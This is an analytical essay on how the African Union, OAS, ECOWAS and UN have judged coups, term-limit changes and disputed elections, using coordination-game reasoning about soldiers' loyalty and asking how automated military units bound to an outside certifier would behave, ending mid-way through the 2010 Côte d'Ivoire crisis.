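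Madagascar had gone through something similar in 2009 with the opposite result. President Marc Ravalomanana resigned under pressure from the army and the opposition, and handed power to a group of officers, who passed it to Andry Rajoelina, the mayor of the capital. Madagascar's constitutional court backed Rajoelina, although at 34 he was six years too young to be president. The council suspended the country despite the resignation and the court's support. It may have treated the two cases differently because Mugabe's successor came from his own ruling party, while Ravalomanana's was an opponent.

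Political Geography Now overlooks Zimbabwe and treats Chad in 2021 as the first real exception to the policy on coups. Chad's president, Idriss Déby, reportedly died on the battlefield that April. The army ignored the constitution's rules for the succession, suspended the constitution, and installed his son Mahamat. The African Union denounced the takeover but let the soldiers stay in power on the condition that they leave within 18 months. It did nothing when a committee linked to the military government extended that deadline by two years. Mahamat Déby won a presidential election in 2024.

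The council had already dealt with this situation twice. Togo's president, Gnassingbé Eyadéma, died in February 2005 after 38 years in power. The president of the National Assembly should have served as interim president for up to sixty days, but the army closed the borders to keep him out and installed Eyadéma's son Faure. A compliant parliament then rewrote the constitution to let Faure serve out his father's term. The council condemned "constitutional modifications intended to legally window dress the coup d'état" and later suspended Togo. It also suspended Guinea in 2008, when soldiers took power hours after the president's death.

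The council was strict with Mali, too, only six weeks after Déby's death. Africanews' *Coups why the AU acted tough on Mali but ignored Chad* (2021) reports that the council suspended Mali on 1 June after Colonel Assimi Goïta turned against the head of the transitional government. That government had come out of Goïta's earlier coup, so the council was defending an unelected government in Mali while tolerating a new military one in Chad.

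### Presidents who changed the constitution

The African Union has never suspended a state because its president removed a term limit. The best-documented case is Niger in 2009. The constitution allowed two five-year terms, and President Mamadou Tandja's second was due to end in December. He used a referendum that August to abolish the limit and give himself three more years. Niger's constitutional court declared the changes unconstitutional, and Tandja dissolved parliament, assumed emergency powers and dissolved the court.

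ECOWAS stopped backing Niger's candidates for international posts and refused to hold meetings there, the two lightest penalties in its 2001 protocol. It also threatened suspension unless Tandja postponed a legislative election. The African Union's council endorsed these measures on 29 October 2009 but threatened no penalties of its own. Soldiers overthrew Tandja the following February, and the council suspended Niger the next day. It then demanded a return to the constitution in force before Tandja's referendum. This demand implied that his changes were illegal, but the council had not punished him for them.

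Guinea followed much the same course a decade later. President Alpha Condé won a third term in 2020 after a referendum on a new constitution that allowed him to stand again. The council suspended Guinea only in 2021, when soldiers removed him.

The council had an excuse in 2009 that it has not had since 2012, when the African Charter, the first African Union text to ban constitutional coups, took effect. Amani Africa, a research organisation that follows African Union policy, argued in August 2026 that the problem is a failure to apply the rules, since the Charter already covers the removal of term limits. It also pointed out that commitments by African leaders in 2000 and 2002 included an inviolable limit on the time elected leaders may serve.

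Leaders wrote a more detailed rule in the Malabo Protocol of 2014, but the protocol is still not in force. It would also count late changes to electoral law made without broad political consensus as unconstitutional changes of government, and would let a future African court try all such changes of government as international crimes.

### Coup leaders who won the next election

The ban on coup leaders standing in the elections that restore democracy began as a response to abuses. After soldiers seized power in Mauritania in August 2008, their leader, General Mohamed Ould Aziz, resigned as head of state the following April to run for president as a civilian, and he won. In Guinea, Captain Moussa Dadis Camara said in August 2009 that he might also run. On 28 September his soldiers fired on a peaceful demonstration against his candidacy, killing at least 156 people.

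Mediators backed by the African Union and ECOWAS then helped negotiate a transition in Guinea that barred junta members from the presidential election. In February 2010, while this was still happening, the African Union's Assembly decided that the perpetrators of any unconstitutional change should stay out of the elections that follow it. The decision also covers states that have not joined the African Charter. Omorogbe, writing soon afterwards, believed that the African Union had learned its lesson and no longer let coup leaders legitimise themselves through elections.

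Egypt was the first major exception. General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi led the coup of July 2013 and won the presidential election of 2014. The council readmitted Egypt on 17 June 2014. According to Amani Africa, the council explicitly stated that its decision reflected Egypt's circumstances and did not change the rule against coup leaders standing for election. Amani Africa recommends the same approach whenever politics forces a departure from the rules, because acknowledging an exception keeps the rule in place. This is sensible only if exceptions remain rare, and two more followed within twelve years.

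General Brice Oligui Nguema, who had overthrown Ali Bongo in Gabon, won an election in April 2025, and the council lifted the suspension immediately. Gabon is not a party to the African Charter, so it could at least argue that article 25(4) did not bind it. Guinea is a party, and its junta leader, Mamady Doumbouya, won the election of 28 December 2025. According to an African Union notice of 22 January 2026, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the organisation's Commission, told the council that Guinea had effectively returned to constitutional order and urged it to readmit the country. The notice does not mention article 25(4).

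The council agreed and praised the "successful organization" of the vote. Opposition candidates complained of widespread irregularities, and a civil society group called the election a "charade", according to Africanews. Doumbouya had banned demonstrations, and his rivals had faced arrest, trial or exile. Guinea thus became the clearest case of a breach of the ban on candidacies, which the country's 2009 massacre had done much to produce.

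Both generals attended the February 2026 summit as presidents. Youssouf declared there that the African Union would have no tolerance for unconstitutional changes of power, according to the Senegalese news site PressAfrik. The same summit elected Gabon to the Peace and Security Council. ISS calls the choice "a seeming violation" of the protocol's criteria for members. A draft decision asked the Commission's lawyers to prepare guidelines for applying those criteria, but the summit dropped the request from the final text.

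The council has also readmitted states before any election, while soldiers kept much of their power. Mali returned in October 2020 under a transitional government with Goïta as vice-president, and seven months later he removed the head of that government. Sudan returned in September 2019 because it had formed a joint civilian and military government, which the army overthrew two years later.

Whether the African Union has suspended a country is therefore a poor guide to who lawfully governs it. Suspension shows that someone took power by force, but readmission may mean only that the same person has since held and won an election. An automated force that used these decisions to choose whom to obey would have rejected Oligui Nguema in August 2023 and obeyed him from the spring of 2025.

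### Honduras and the OAS

On 28 June 2009, Honduran soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. Zelaya had been pressing for a public vote on whether to rewrite the constitution, and the Supreme Court had ordered his arrest. Congress swore in Roberto Micheletti, the head of Congress, to replace him. The new government could therefore claim the support of both the court and the legislature.

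The OAS rejected that claim. Its General Assembly gave the new government three days to reinstate Zelaya, then suspended Honduras on 4 July. All the other members voted for suspension, although the Democratic Charter requires only two thirds. Hardt and Sasley (2018), in *Membership Suspension across Five Regional Organizations*, record a coup as the reason. This outside verdict was unusually clear because the OAS identified the lawful president as well as the breach. It also contradicted the country's highest court.

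Zelaya never got his office back. He slipped back into the country in September 2009 and stayed in the Brazilian embassy until his term expired in January 2010. Micheletti's government held the election already scheduled for November 2009, and the winner, Porfirio Lobo, took over when Zelaya's term ended. The suspension was supposed to restore Zelaya's presidency, but Honduras regained its seat in June 2011, more than a year after that presidency had expired and shortly after an agreement allowed him to return home as a private citizen.

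The OAS has not suspended another member under the Democratic Charter since, although Venezuela's elections have produced much longer disputes. Like the African Union, it found it easier to reach a majority against men who had flown a president out of the country than against a president who stayed in office.

### ECOWAS from Niger to Benin

ECOWAS made its strongest threats after the coup in Niger on 26 July 2023, when soldiers detained the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. Four days later, ECOWAS leaders closed their borders with Niger, froze Niger's assets and halted financial transactions with the country. They gave the soldiers a week to reinstate Bazoum and warned that they might use force otherwise. ECOWAS had imposed a similar blockade on Mali in January 2022, after the junta put off elections, but not on Burkina Faso or Guinea, which had also had coups.

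The week passed without an invasion. ECOWAS then ordered its standby force, a pool of troops pledged by member states, to prepare. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves.

The African Union did not support ECOWAS's plan. It had set its own fifteen-day deadline, so the soldiers faced two ultimatums with different dates. When the council suspended Niger, it took note of the standby force and asked for a study of the economic, social and security implications of sending it, according to JURIST's *African Union suspends Niger over coup, calls for restoration of democracy* (2023). ISS's *Have AU PSC informal consultations impacted post-coup transitions* argues that this disagreement eroded the continent's consensus against coups and left each organisation to manage the transitions in its own way.

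On 28 January 2024 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. Less than a month later ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions on Niger, citing humanitarian reasons, although it had not obtained Bazoum's release or a date for elections. The withdrawals took effect in January 2025. New Vision's *AU condemns foiled mutiny in Niger* (2026) reports that Bazoum was still in detention in September 2026.

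ECOWAS did use force in Benin. On 7 December 2025 soldiers announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Troops loyal to Talon fought back, Nigeria sent aircraft and soldiers at the Beninese government's request, and ECOWAS ordered units of its standby force to deploy. The coup failed the same day.

In Benin, Talon's government was still functioning and could invite foreign troops, and part of the army was fighting on its side. In Niger, Bazoum's own presidential guard had taken him captive. Outside forces only had to reinforce an existing defence in Benin, whereas in Niger they would have had to invade a large country and defeat its army. ECOWAS also did not send troops to reverse the coup in Guinea-Bissau, which took place eleven days before the attempt in Benin. Its willingness to fight in these cases followed the military situation more closely than the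 seriousness of the breach.

### Explaining the unevenness

The usual explanation is that heads of state protect one another. Omorogbe called the African Union "a club of incumbents" because it had favoured existing governments whatever they had done. Mauritania's Maaouya Ould Taya and Guinea's Lansana Conté both came to power in coups and then held elections that their opponents considered unfair or refused to contest. The council never acted against either man, but it acted within days when soldiers replaced them.

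Omorogbe also objected that the policy could punish coups that advance democracy. The officers who overthrew Ould Taya in 2005 held a referendum that limited presidents to two terms, and then a genuine election. But Mauritania stayed suspended until after that election, about twenty months after the coup. Omorogbe wanted a more nuanced policy, although the council could hardly have known in August 2005 that these officers would keep their promises.

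The council's reading of its own rules supports the charge. It has interpreted its powers broadly against soldiers, even where the Lomé definition did not clearly apply, but has made little use of the African Charter's broad wording on constitutional changes, which it has had since 2012. Its present membership adds to the suspicion, as ISS notes that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political liberty, considers eight of the fifteen members "not free".

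But if presidents feared only coups, they would not have given Gabon's general a seat on the council. They seem to protect whoever holds power, including former coup leaders once they have held an election. Sometimes a junta gets support even without holding one. In late August 2026 part of Niger's army mutinied against the junta, which put the mutiny down with the help of its Russian allies. Youssouf condemned any attempt to take power by force, although Niger was still suspended and the government he was defending had itself taken power by force. He also repeated, according to Sahel Intelligence's *L’UA condamne toute tentative de prise de pouvoir par la force*, that the African Union would support a return to constitutional order.

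A more charitable explanation is that coups are easier to prove. A coup that soldiers announce on television needs little investigation, while a president who has won a referendum can argue that the people agreed. Tandja's case counts against this explanation, because his own constitutional court had ruled against him and the council had no difficult legal question left to decide. But the African Charter was not yet in force then. Later presidents who wanted more time in office have usually secured a referendum or a favourable court ruling first, so there has been no equally clear test under the present rules.

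Security interests probably explain why the African Union did not suspend Chad. Political Geography Now suggests that the AU considered exclusion too damaging, since Chad's army was a leading force against groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State, and perhaps shielded its neighbours from the chaos in Libya. But the council suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which are fighting such groups on their own soil, and Egypt, one of the continent's strongest military powers, although the same reasoning would have spared them. Security interests may have softened the council's tone since. The AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026) on Burkina Faso and Niger, adopted in July, commended both governments for progress in relations with their neighbours and in social and economic policy, and asked for more support for their security forces. It called for a speedy return to constitutional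 order but set no deadline.

Regional rivalry explains some of the differences in severity and timing. After Faure Gnassingbé resigned as Togo's president in February 2005, ECOWAS lifted its sanctions the next day, while the African Union waited until he had won the April election. Sudan remains suspended from the African Union, but its foreign minister says it is a full member of IGAD, the East African regional bloc. Such disagreements let a suspended government choose the organisation that treats it best, but they do not explain why all of these organisations are stricter with soldiers than with presidents.

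The fear of losing members is the hardest explanation to test, since no organisation would admit to it. The timing in Niger fits, because ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions within a month of the three states' announcement that they would leave. But the blockade was also hurting ordinary people in Niger and traders in northern Nigeria, which would have been reason enough to lift them. The African Union has less to fear. Morocco left its predecessor in the 1980s over the admission of Western Sahara and stayed away until 2017, but governments suspended for coups have generally tried to get back in, as Sudan is doing now. If the African Union were simply afraid of driving members away, it could have readmitted the three Sahel states after they left ECOWAS, but it has kept them all suspended.

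## Do outside penalties change what soldiers do?

An officer loses nothing directly when the African Union bars his foreign minister from a meeting. An outside verdict can change whom he obeys only if it puts his pay or future at risk, or changes what he expects other officers to do.

Outside penalties affect soldiers most slowly through their pay. Donors suspend aid, neighbours close borders and freeze state accounts, and eventually the government may struggle to pay its army. ECOWAS took most of these steps after Niger's 2023 coup. IPS Journal's *Not every crisis needs a gun* reports that the sanctions, which included travel bans on the junta's leaders, hit the country's more than 25 million people hard. The junta stayed in power. Rulers who control the treasury can pay soldiers before teachers, so the army may be the last to feel the shortage.

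Travel bans and the threat of prosecution worry a general with a house abroad more than a corporal who has never left the country, and prosecution deters only people who think they might lose. General Gilbert Diendéré led a coup in Burkina Faso in September 2015 that collapsed the same month. According to Schiel (2017), in *Silent Guns*, the regular army was influenced by the reactions to the coup and threatened to retake the capital. After brief fighting the plotters returned to barracks, and Diendéré and 23 others soon faced charges of crimes against humanity. But they faced charges because they had been defeated, and the men who led successful coups in Egypt and Gabon became presidents.

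Soldiers usually have to choose a side within hours or days, long before aid cuts or trials take effect. An outsider's statement can arrive that quickly, and one theory of coups explains why it might be enough to sway them.

### Why officers join the likelier winner

The political scientist Naunihal Singh set out this theory in his book *Seizing Power* (2014). He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Older accounts treat a coup as a battle, which the more competent side wins, or as a violent election among officers, which the more popular cause wins. Singh interviewed Ghanaian officers who had taken part in several coups, on the rebels' side or the government's. Most told him that their politics had little to do with their choice (Orbach 2017,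 *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*). They joined the side that looked more likely to win, out of self-interest and to avoid wasting their soldiers' lives.

Plotters therefore try to make the result look settled before it is. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh says that "a coup has to appear to be inevitable", and that plotters do this by seizing the main television or radio stations and shutting down the rest. The broadcast should claim that the army has already joined, which can become true because officers believe it. Singh calls this "making a fact" (Sutton 2016, in a review of *Seizing Power*).

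The same trick can defeat a coup. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. According to Orbach, Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were decrepit old men whose troops were deserting in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their soldiers would disobey, and they called off the attack on parliament at the last moment.

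Singh's statistics are less persuasive than his case studies. In his database of all known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, coups led by senior officers succeed more often, and past outcomes predict later ones. He takes both patterns as evidence that expectations affect whether coups succeed, since officers believe a general more readily than a captain. Sutton objects that the argument rests on only these two patterns, and that a general may win simply because he commands more firepower. In addition, seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana.

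Coup plotters who control the broadcasts can still fail. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that Turkey's plotters took over the state broadcaster in 2016 and still lost. President Erdoğan reached the nation through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Benin's plotters also seized the national broadcaster in December 2025 and lost within the day (Dersso, 2025, *Guinea-Bissau, not Benin, the real test of the efficacy of ECOWAS's response*). Rabinowitz also doubts Singh's reading of a 1967 attempt in Ghana. The plotters there controlled the messages until loyal mid-level officers arrested them, so loyalty seems to have mattered more than messages.

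In Orbach's best counterexample to Singh, Japan in February 1936, the emperor played a role close to that of an outside certifier. Junior officers killed several leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. The senior generals were divided, and some of the undecided considered joining the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. His intervention ruined the rebels' chances, although the army took three days to end the revolt because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital. Orbach concludes that ideology and civilians matter more than Singh allows. The emperor's order was effective because even the rebels regarded his authority as divine. No regional organisation has that standing with both sides of a disputed election, so its statements will influence officers mostly by changing what they expect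 one another to do.

### Two commanders and one announcement

*Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models an army as many officers who each want to join a coup only if others do. An example with two commanders is enough to show how an outside announcement after an election can change whether such an army joins a coup.

Suppose an incumbent and a challenger both claim the presidency. Commander A prefers the incumbent and commander B the challenger, but both dread fighting each other. In this invented scoring, each commander gets 2 if both back his favourite, 1 if both back the other claimant, and 0 if they split.

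| | B backs the incumbent | B backs the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the incumbent** | A gets 2, B gets 1 | Both get 0 |
| **A backs the challenger** | Both get 0 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |

Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will back the challenger. On average, A gets *q* × 1 from backing the challenger and (1 − *q*) × 2 from backing the incumbent, so he does better with the challenger only if *q* is above two thirds. B, who likes the challenger, does better backing him if he thinks the probability that A will do the same is above one third.

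Suppose an army has two commanders, A, who prefers the incumbent, and B, who prefers the challenger. Each values a united army behind his preferred candidate at 2, a united army behind the other candidate at 1, and a split army at 0. If each thinks the other is equally likely to back either candidate, A backs the incumbent, B backs the challenger, and the army splits. Suppose a regional organisation then announces on the radio that the challenger won. A hears it, knows that B has heard it, and knows that B knows he has. If A now sees a three-quarters chance that B will back the challenger, backing the challenger is worth 0.75 to him and backing the incumbent 0.5. He changes sides and the army stays together, even though he still prefers the incumbent and may think the organisation is wrong.

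The announcement has to be public. If an envoy told A privately, A would learn what the organisation thinks but not what B has heard, so his estimate of what B will do would hardly change. A rival announcement can undo the effect. If a foreign power declares that the incumbent won, *q* may fall back towards one half and the army may split again. The arithmetic is the same if the organisation has the result wrong, because A responds to what he thinks B will do.

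Penalties affect the same decision. Suppose the organisation credibly threatens a travel ban on any officer who backs the incumbent, and A values that loss at 0.5. Backing the incumbent now earns him 0.5 less whatever B does, so he switches once he thinks the chance that B will switch is above one half, rather than two thirds. If he is certain that B will stay with the incumbent, though, the penalty would have to exceed 2 before he switched. A modest penalty can therefore help a public verdict to sway an army whose officers are unsure of one another, but it will do little if they are confident that the others will back the incumbent.

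Little's model suggests that when a regime has survived earlier attempts to remove it, every officer knows it is fairly strong and knows that the others know it. Officers may then stay loyal however unhappy they become, because each expects the rest to do the same. An outside verdict against the ruler of such a regime has to overcome years of evidence that officers don't turn against it.

### Did the rules reduce coups?

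Most statistical studies ask whether outside penalties deter coups or shorten the rule of those who stage them. Souaré (2014), in *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d'état*, counts 88 successful military coups in Africa between 1952 and 2012. There were 63 before 1990, 15 between then and the adoption of the Lomé Declaration in July 2000, and 10 afterwards, or roughly 1.7, 1.4 and 0.8 a year. The rate therefore fell more after the Lomé rules than after the Cold War. But few African states were independent in the 1950s, so the first average understates how common coups were at their peak, and Souaré attributes some of the decline to "other factors". Comparing the number of coups before and after a rule cannot separate its effect from that of other changes at the time.

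Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014*, used a statistical model that also accounts for how many democracies surround a country. They found a meaningful decline in coup activity, more pronounced than the effect of the end of the Cold War. They also found that the African Union deterred coups even in states where it should have had little leverage. This counts against the view that money matters most, because plotters in states that could withstand sanctions should then have gone ahead more often. Perhaps plotters feared something else, such as isolation or desertion by fellow officers, or perhaps something unrelated to the African Union was reducing coups everywhere. The data end in 2014, before the recent wave of coups.

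Wobig (2013), in *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat*, looked beyond Africa at treaties that require members to be democracies and provide for suspending those that stop being so. Eight regional organisations had adopted these democracy clauses. Between 1991 and 2008, states bound by them were less likely to experience a coup attempt, and their governments were less likely to fall when one happened. The evidence varied widely from case to case, and Wobig calls the treaties promising but not yet proven. Selection is also a problem, because governments that trust their armies may be more willing to sign.

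In case studies of Honduras, Mali and Thailand, Wobig also finds that plotters consider the treaties when they choose their allies and public justifications. In Honduras, Congress could point to a resignation letter, supposedly from President Zelaya and dated three days before the coup, and his replacement, Roberto Micheletti, claimed "an absolutely legal transition". No country recognised Micheletti's government, and by one estimate the economic sanctions cost as much as $2 billion, but these penalties did not force him out. The prospect of penalties may therefore lead plotters to produce more convincing legal documents instead of giving up, which makes an outside judgment of their claim to power both more necessary and harder to get right.

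In *The International Community's Reaction to Coups*, Shannon, Thyne and colleagues counted the signals that governments and international organisations sent after coups from 1950 to 2011. Coups against democracies and in wealthy countries drew more reaction, but coups in oil-rich states and heavy trading countries did not. International organisations reacted more to coups in Africa and to those after the Cold War. The researchers conclude that norms seem to drive outsiders' reactions more than material interests do. Counting signals may overstate the influence of norms, though, because condemning a coup demands little of a government or organisation.

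Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Even Generals Need Friends*, come closest to measuring whether reactions to coups work. They expected hostile reactions to shorten coup leaders' rule, and combined data on domestic and international reactions with records of how long the leaders stayed in power. They found that international responses profoundly influenced how long leaders lasted, especially when the responses came from strong actors. They found more tentative evidence that states mattered most during the Cold War and international organisations mattered most afterwards.

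Cause and effect may be partly reversed, because outsiders can more safely condemn a junta that already looks likely to fall. The study also covers regimes that took power through coups, so it starts after the soldiers have chosen a side. It can show that international hostility shortens a junta's rule, but not that a statement made on the first night would have stopped soldiers from joining the coup.

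Aid seems to affect what coup leaders do next. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) finds that the vast majority of successful coups before 1990 installed a leader durably in power, while most later ones led to competitive elections. The countries most dependent on Western aid held elections soonest. Donors therefore had some success in getting elections held, which is a much smaller achievement than returning the ousted president to office.

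### The coups since 2020

Much of this research describes a period when coups were becoming rarer. Amani Africa's *Coup d'état continues to surge* counts eleven successful coups in nine African states since 2020. That is about 1.8 a year over the six years to the end of 2025, more than double the rate in Souaré's figures for the years after Lomé. The two counts may define coups slightly differently, but not by enough to explain the gap. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, found that Africa had more successful coups in 2021 than in any year since 1999. The African Union had not repealed any of its rules in the meantime, and had added the ban on coup leaders standing for election.

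Before the recent cluster of coups began in 2021, Tansey judged in *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm* (2017) that the promise of the newer standards "has not been fully met". Those standards asked outsiders to help restore ousted leaders and keep coup leaders out of later politics. Singh, in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, agrees that the norms have eroded and expects them to weaken further, but he does not expect a return to Cold War coup rates. He attributes the recent cluster to coincidence among countries already prone to coups. If he is right, some of the increase is unrelated to penalties.

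Amani Africa blames the African Union and the regional blocs, because their recent practice has reduced the consequences of staging a coup and once again rewards coup leaders with recognition. The Institute for Security Studies' *Sanctions and suspensions not necessarily the solutions* similarly criticises unequal treatment, and adds that neighbouring countries undermine ECOWAS's sanctions. In the two-commander example, both problems lower A's estimate of the chance that B will change sides. An officer who has seen one general become president after a suspension has less reason to expect his colleagues to take the next suspension seriously.

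Plunkett and Tansey (2022), in *Contesting the Anti-Coup Norm*, a study of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, accept evidence that the norm helped to reduce coup attempts, but stress that coup leaders often have allies who offset outside condemnation. According to another Institute for Security Studies analysis, Western partners have lost influence in West Africa as competition with Russia has grown. *Safeguarding the promise of integration* (2023) argues that an economically dominant member helps a bloc to prevent and defeat coups, particularly where the bloc has no formal ban. Nigeria's role in Benin fits that argument, although Nigeria's dominance did not keep Niger's president in office in 2023.

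Soldiers may also take penalties against a president who overstays his term as permission to overthrow him. The army overthrew Niger's President Tandja within months of ECOWAS's penalties against him, although that does not prove that the penalties caused the coup. Penalties can also give officers who were already plotting a better excuse. Singh, in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), describes officers who told him convincingly that they had acted because an elected leader had become less democratic, but who turned out to have been plotting years earlier, when the situation was very different.

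The threat of penalties probably discouraged some coups when plotters expected to stay isolated, and it discourages fewer now. There is much less evidence that penalties change soldiers' minds once a crisis has begun.

### Persuading soldiers and informing machines

If both commanders in the example are instead automated units, each with an allegiance rule to obey whomever the certifier names, the scores no longer matter, because neither unit wants pay, fears prison or prefers a candidate. Nor does *q* matter, since neither unit's choice depends on its guess about the other. When the certifier names the challenger, both units obey him. The verdict need not be public, as long as each unit receives it and can check that it is genuine.

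The qualities that help an outsider persuade soldiers are therefore of little use with an automated force. Thyne and colleagues found that reactions from strong actors matter most, but a machine that follows a fixed rule would obey a small office with no budget as readily as a superpower. The certifier does not need aid to withdraw or an emperor's authority, but it does need to be right. A human commander may disbelieve a wrong verdict or stall until someone corrects it, while an automated unit would act on it at once. An organisation that misjudges an election today may sway a wavering army, but the same mistake with an automated force would give the wrong claimant control of the whole force.

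The certifier's speed matters for a related reason. Officers who have heard nothing can wait in barracks and telephone one another, but an automated unit has to do something in the meantime, even if that is only to keep obeying the person who held office before the vote. If so, the incumbent gains from every day of delay and has a motive to cause it. The certifier's independence also matters more for an automated force. A government that bribes or threatens the certifier that a human army relies on changes officers' expectations, which a rival announcement may reverse. The same bribe or threat would give the government control of an automated force.

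Persuasion would still matter where people and machines serve together. If commander B's unit is automated and the certifier names the challenger, A knows that B's unit will back the challenger, so *q* is 1 and A has every reason to do the same. A verdict addressed only to machines could therefore determine what the soldiers beside them do, even those who think it is false.

Pay and fear would still influence the people who maintain the machines and can rewrite the allegiance rule. Travel bans and prosecutions could discourage them from tampering with it, and this may be the most useful remaining purpose of outside penalties. Research on coups and sanctions measures how often soldiers seize power and how long they keep it. It gives little guidance on whether an outside certifier correctly identifies the lawful government, which is what matters for an automated force.

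## What happened when outsiders named the winner in Côte d'Ivoire and The Gambia?

Two West African crises offer evidence on whether an outside body can identify an election's winner and whether soldiers then obey that person. In Côte d'Ivoire in 2010, a United Nations envoy certified that the president had lost. The army stayed with the president for four months, and it took a war to remove him. In The Gambia in 2016, the president accepted defeat but changed his mind a week later. Neighbouring governments insisted on the original result, and he left seven weeks after the vote with almost no fighting.

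### The UN's mandate in Côte d'Ivoire

A civil war split Côte d'Ivoire in 2002, leaving rebels in control of the north and President Laurent Gbagbo's government in control of the south. In the Pretoria Agreement of 2005, Ivorian leaders asked the UN to help them hold credible elections. The Security Council responded in July 2007 with resolution 1765, which made the Secretary-General's special representative in the country responsible for certifying the elections. This official also headed the peacekeeping mission, UNOCI. When Ivorians voted in late 2010, Choi Young-jin, a South Korean diplomat, held the post.

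Under the resolution, the envoy had to certify that every stage of the process provided the guarantees needed for an open, free, fair and transparent election. He could arguably have done that by approving or rejecting the process without naming a winner. In a leaflet for the public, UNOCI (2009) described a broader role, in which the envoy would judge the election on five points: peace, the inclusion of eligible voters and candidates, fair state media, the voters' list and the results. He would certify the list and the results explicitly. He would not allow anyone to contest the certified results undemocratically, and as head of the peacekeeping mission he would protect them by all means at his disposal.

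UNOCI admitted that this would be a challenge. In East Timor in 2007 and Nepal in 2008, the UN had certified elections that it had helped to organise, whereas Ivorians would run this one themselves. If the envoy found a problem, he would raise it first with the people responsible, then with the country's political leaders, the official mediator and finally the Security Council. The leaflet did not cover what would happen if the country's highest electoral judge disagreed with him.

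Choi certified the first-round result on 12 November, twelve days after the vote (*Statement on the Certification of the Final Result of the First Round*, 2010). The run-off on 28 November was between Gbagbo and Alassane Ouattara, a former prime minister whose strongest support was in the north.

### How Choi checked the count

Choi (2010) explained his method publicly on 8 December. He had used three sets of figures and ignored the totals announced by the Ivorian institutions. On election night, 721 UNOCI staff, each at a different preselected polling station, phoned in the results posted there. Two days later, 19 others reported the figures from the 19 regional electoral commissions. Choi already thought the winner was almost certain, but he kept the figures to himself until he had finished the third check.

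That check covered all of the roughly 20,000 tally sheets, the forms on which each polling station records its count. UNOCI received them from the Ivorian authorities on 30 November. A team of 120 trained staff worked around the clock in three shifts, looking for missing signatures and signs of fraud. They discarded some sheets and checked where those came from, because discarding sheets mostly from one candidate's strongholds would have tilted the result. The discarded sheets were scattered at random. The team finished on the evening of 2 December. The percentages almost matched the regional figures and were very close to the election-night sample.

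Using several sources protects against tampering after the count. Anyone who replaced a tally sheet on its way to Abidjan would have had to change the regional figures as well, and could not have changed what UN staff had already read at the polling station. But all three checks start from the polling officials' count. If someone had stuffed a ballot box, or armed men had kept voters at home, the distorted figure would have appeared in all three.

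Choi relied on other evidence to rule that out. UN observers on five routes had found representatives of both candidates in every polling station they visited. UNOCI's police commissioner had mapped reports of violence on election day and found fewer incidents in the north than in the west. Choi also argued that turnout could not have been above 81 per cent if violence had stopped people from voting. This is his weakest argument, because national turnout is weak evidence about particular districts, and ballot stuffing also raises turnout. He published no vote totals of his own in the certification or the explanation, so the public had to take his word that the three sets of figures agreed.

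### The Constitutional Council's ruling

While Choi's staff were counting, the electoral commission was split, and on 30 November the government's security forces increased their "protection" of its headquarters. On 2 December the commission's president, Youssouf Bakayoko, announced the provisional result from the Golf Hotel in Abidjan, Ouattara's base. Ouattara had 54.10 per cent and Gbagbo 45.90 per cent.

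That evening the president of the Constitutional Council, Paul Yao N'Dré, an ally whom Gbagbo had appointed, declared the announcement void because the commission had missed a three-day deadline. The next day he cancelled the votes in nine northern departments and declared Gbagbo the winner with 51.45 per cent. According to the Council, turnout was now 71.28 per cent. If the voters' list had not changed, the Council had thrown out about one vote in eight, and more than nine in ten of those must have been for Ouattara.

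Gbagbo's camp complained that violence had kept people from voting in those departments, and that his representatives had not signed some of the tally sheets there. Choi tested the second complaint by removing every unsigned sheet from those departments, and the result barely changed. In his *Statement on the Certification of the Result of the Second Round*, Choi (2010) also concluded that Ouattara would still have won even if all of the camp's complaints about tally sheets were taken into account. The Council could make Gbagbo the winner only by cancelling the results of whole departments over faults in some of their polling stations. Choi certified Ouattara's victory on 3 December, the day of the Council's ruling.

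The main objection to this is that the Ivorian constitution made the Constitutional Council the final judge of presidential elections, with no foreign official above it. Choi himself asked whether UNOCI had to respect the Council's verdict under all circumstances, and replied that the Ivorian government had accepted his role as certifier. Five days later he added that he was not interfering in Ivorian affairs, since the country's leaders had asked for certification in the Pretoria Agreement and the UN had not sought the task.

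Choi's reply shows that he was entitled to give a verdict, but not quite that his verdict outranked the Constitutional Council's. Ivorian leaders could agree to a certifier without agreeing that he could overrule the constitution's judge, and resolution 1765 does not mention that power. One of Choi's criteria also accepted results that were challenged peacefully through the appropriate channels, and the Council was such a channel. On the other hand, Ivorian leaders had brought in an outsider because they did not trust one another's institutions, and a certifier who had to give way whenever the president's appointees disagreed with him would have been useless to them. Choi had a stronger case on the facts, because his result held even without the sheets that Gbagbo's side disputed.

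### What the outsiders said in December, and what the army did

Both men took the presidential oath on 4 December, Gbagbo at the palace and Ouattara at a hotel in Abidjan, according to *Côte d'Ivoire*, a chronology by the New York research organisation Security Council Report. Gbagbo's prime minister, Guillaume Soro, a former rebel leader, resigned that day and became Ouattara's. UN peacekeepers guarded the hotel. The regular army and police still obeyed Gbagbo in the south, while Soro's former rebels had kept their own troops in the north since the civil war.

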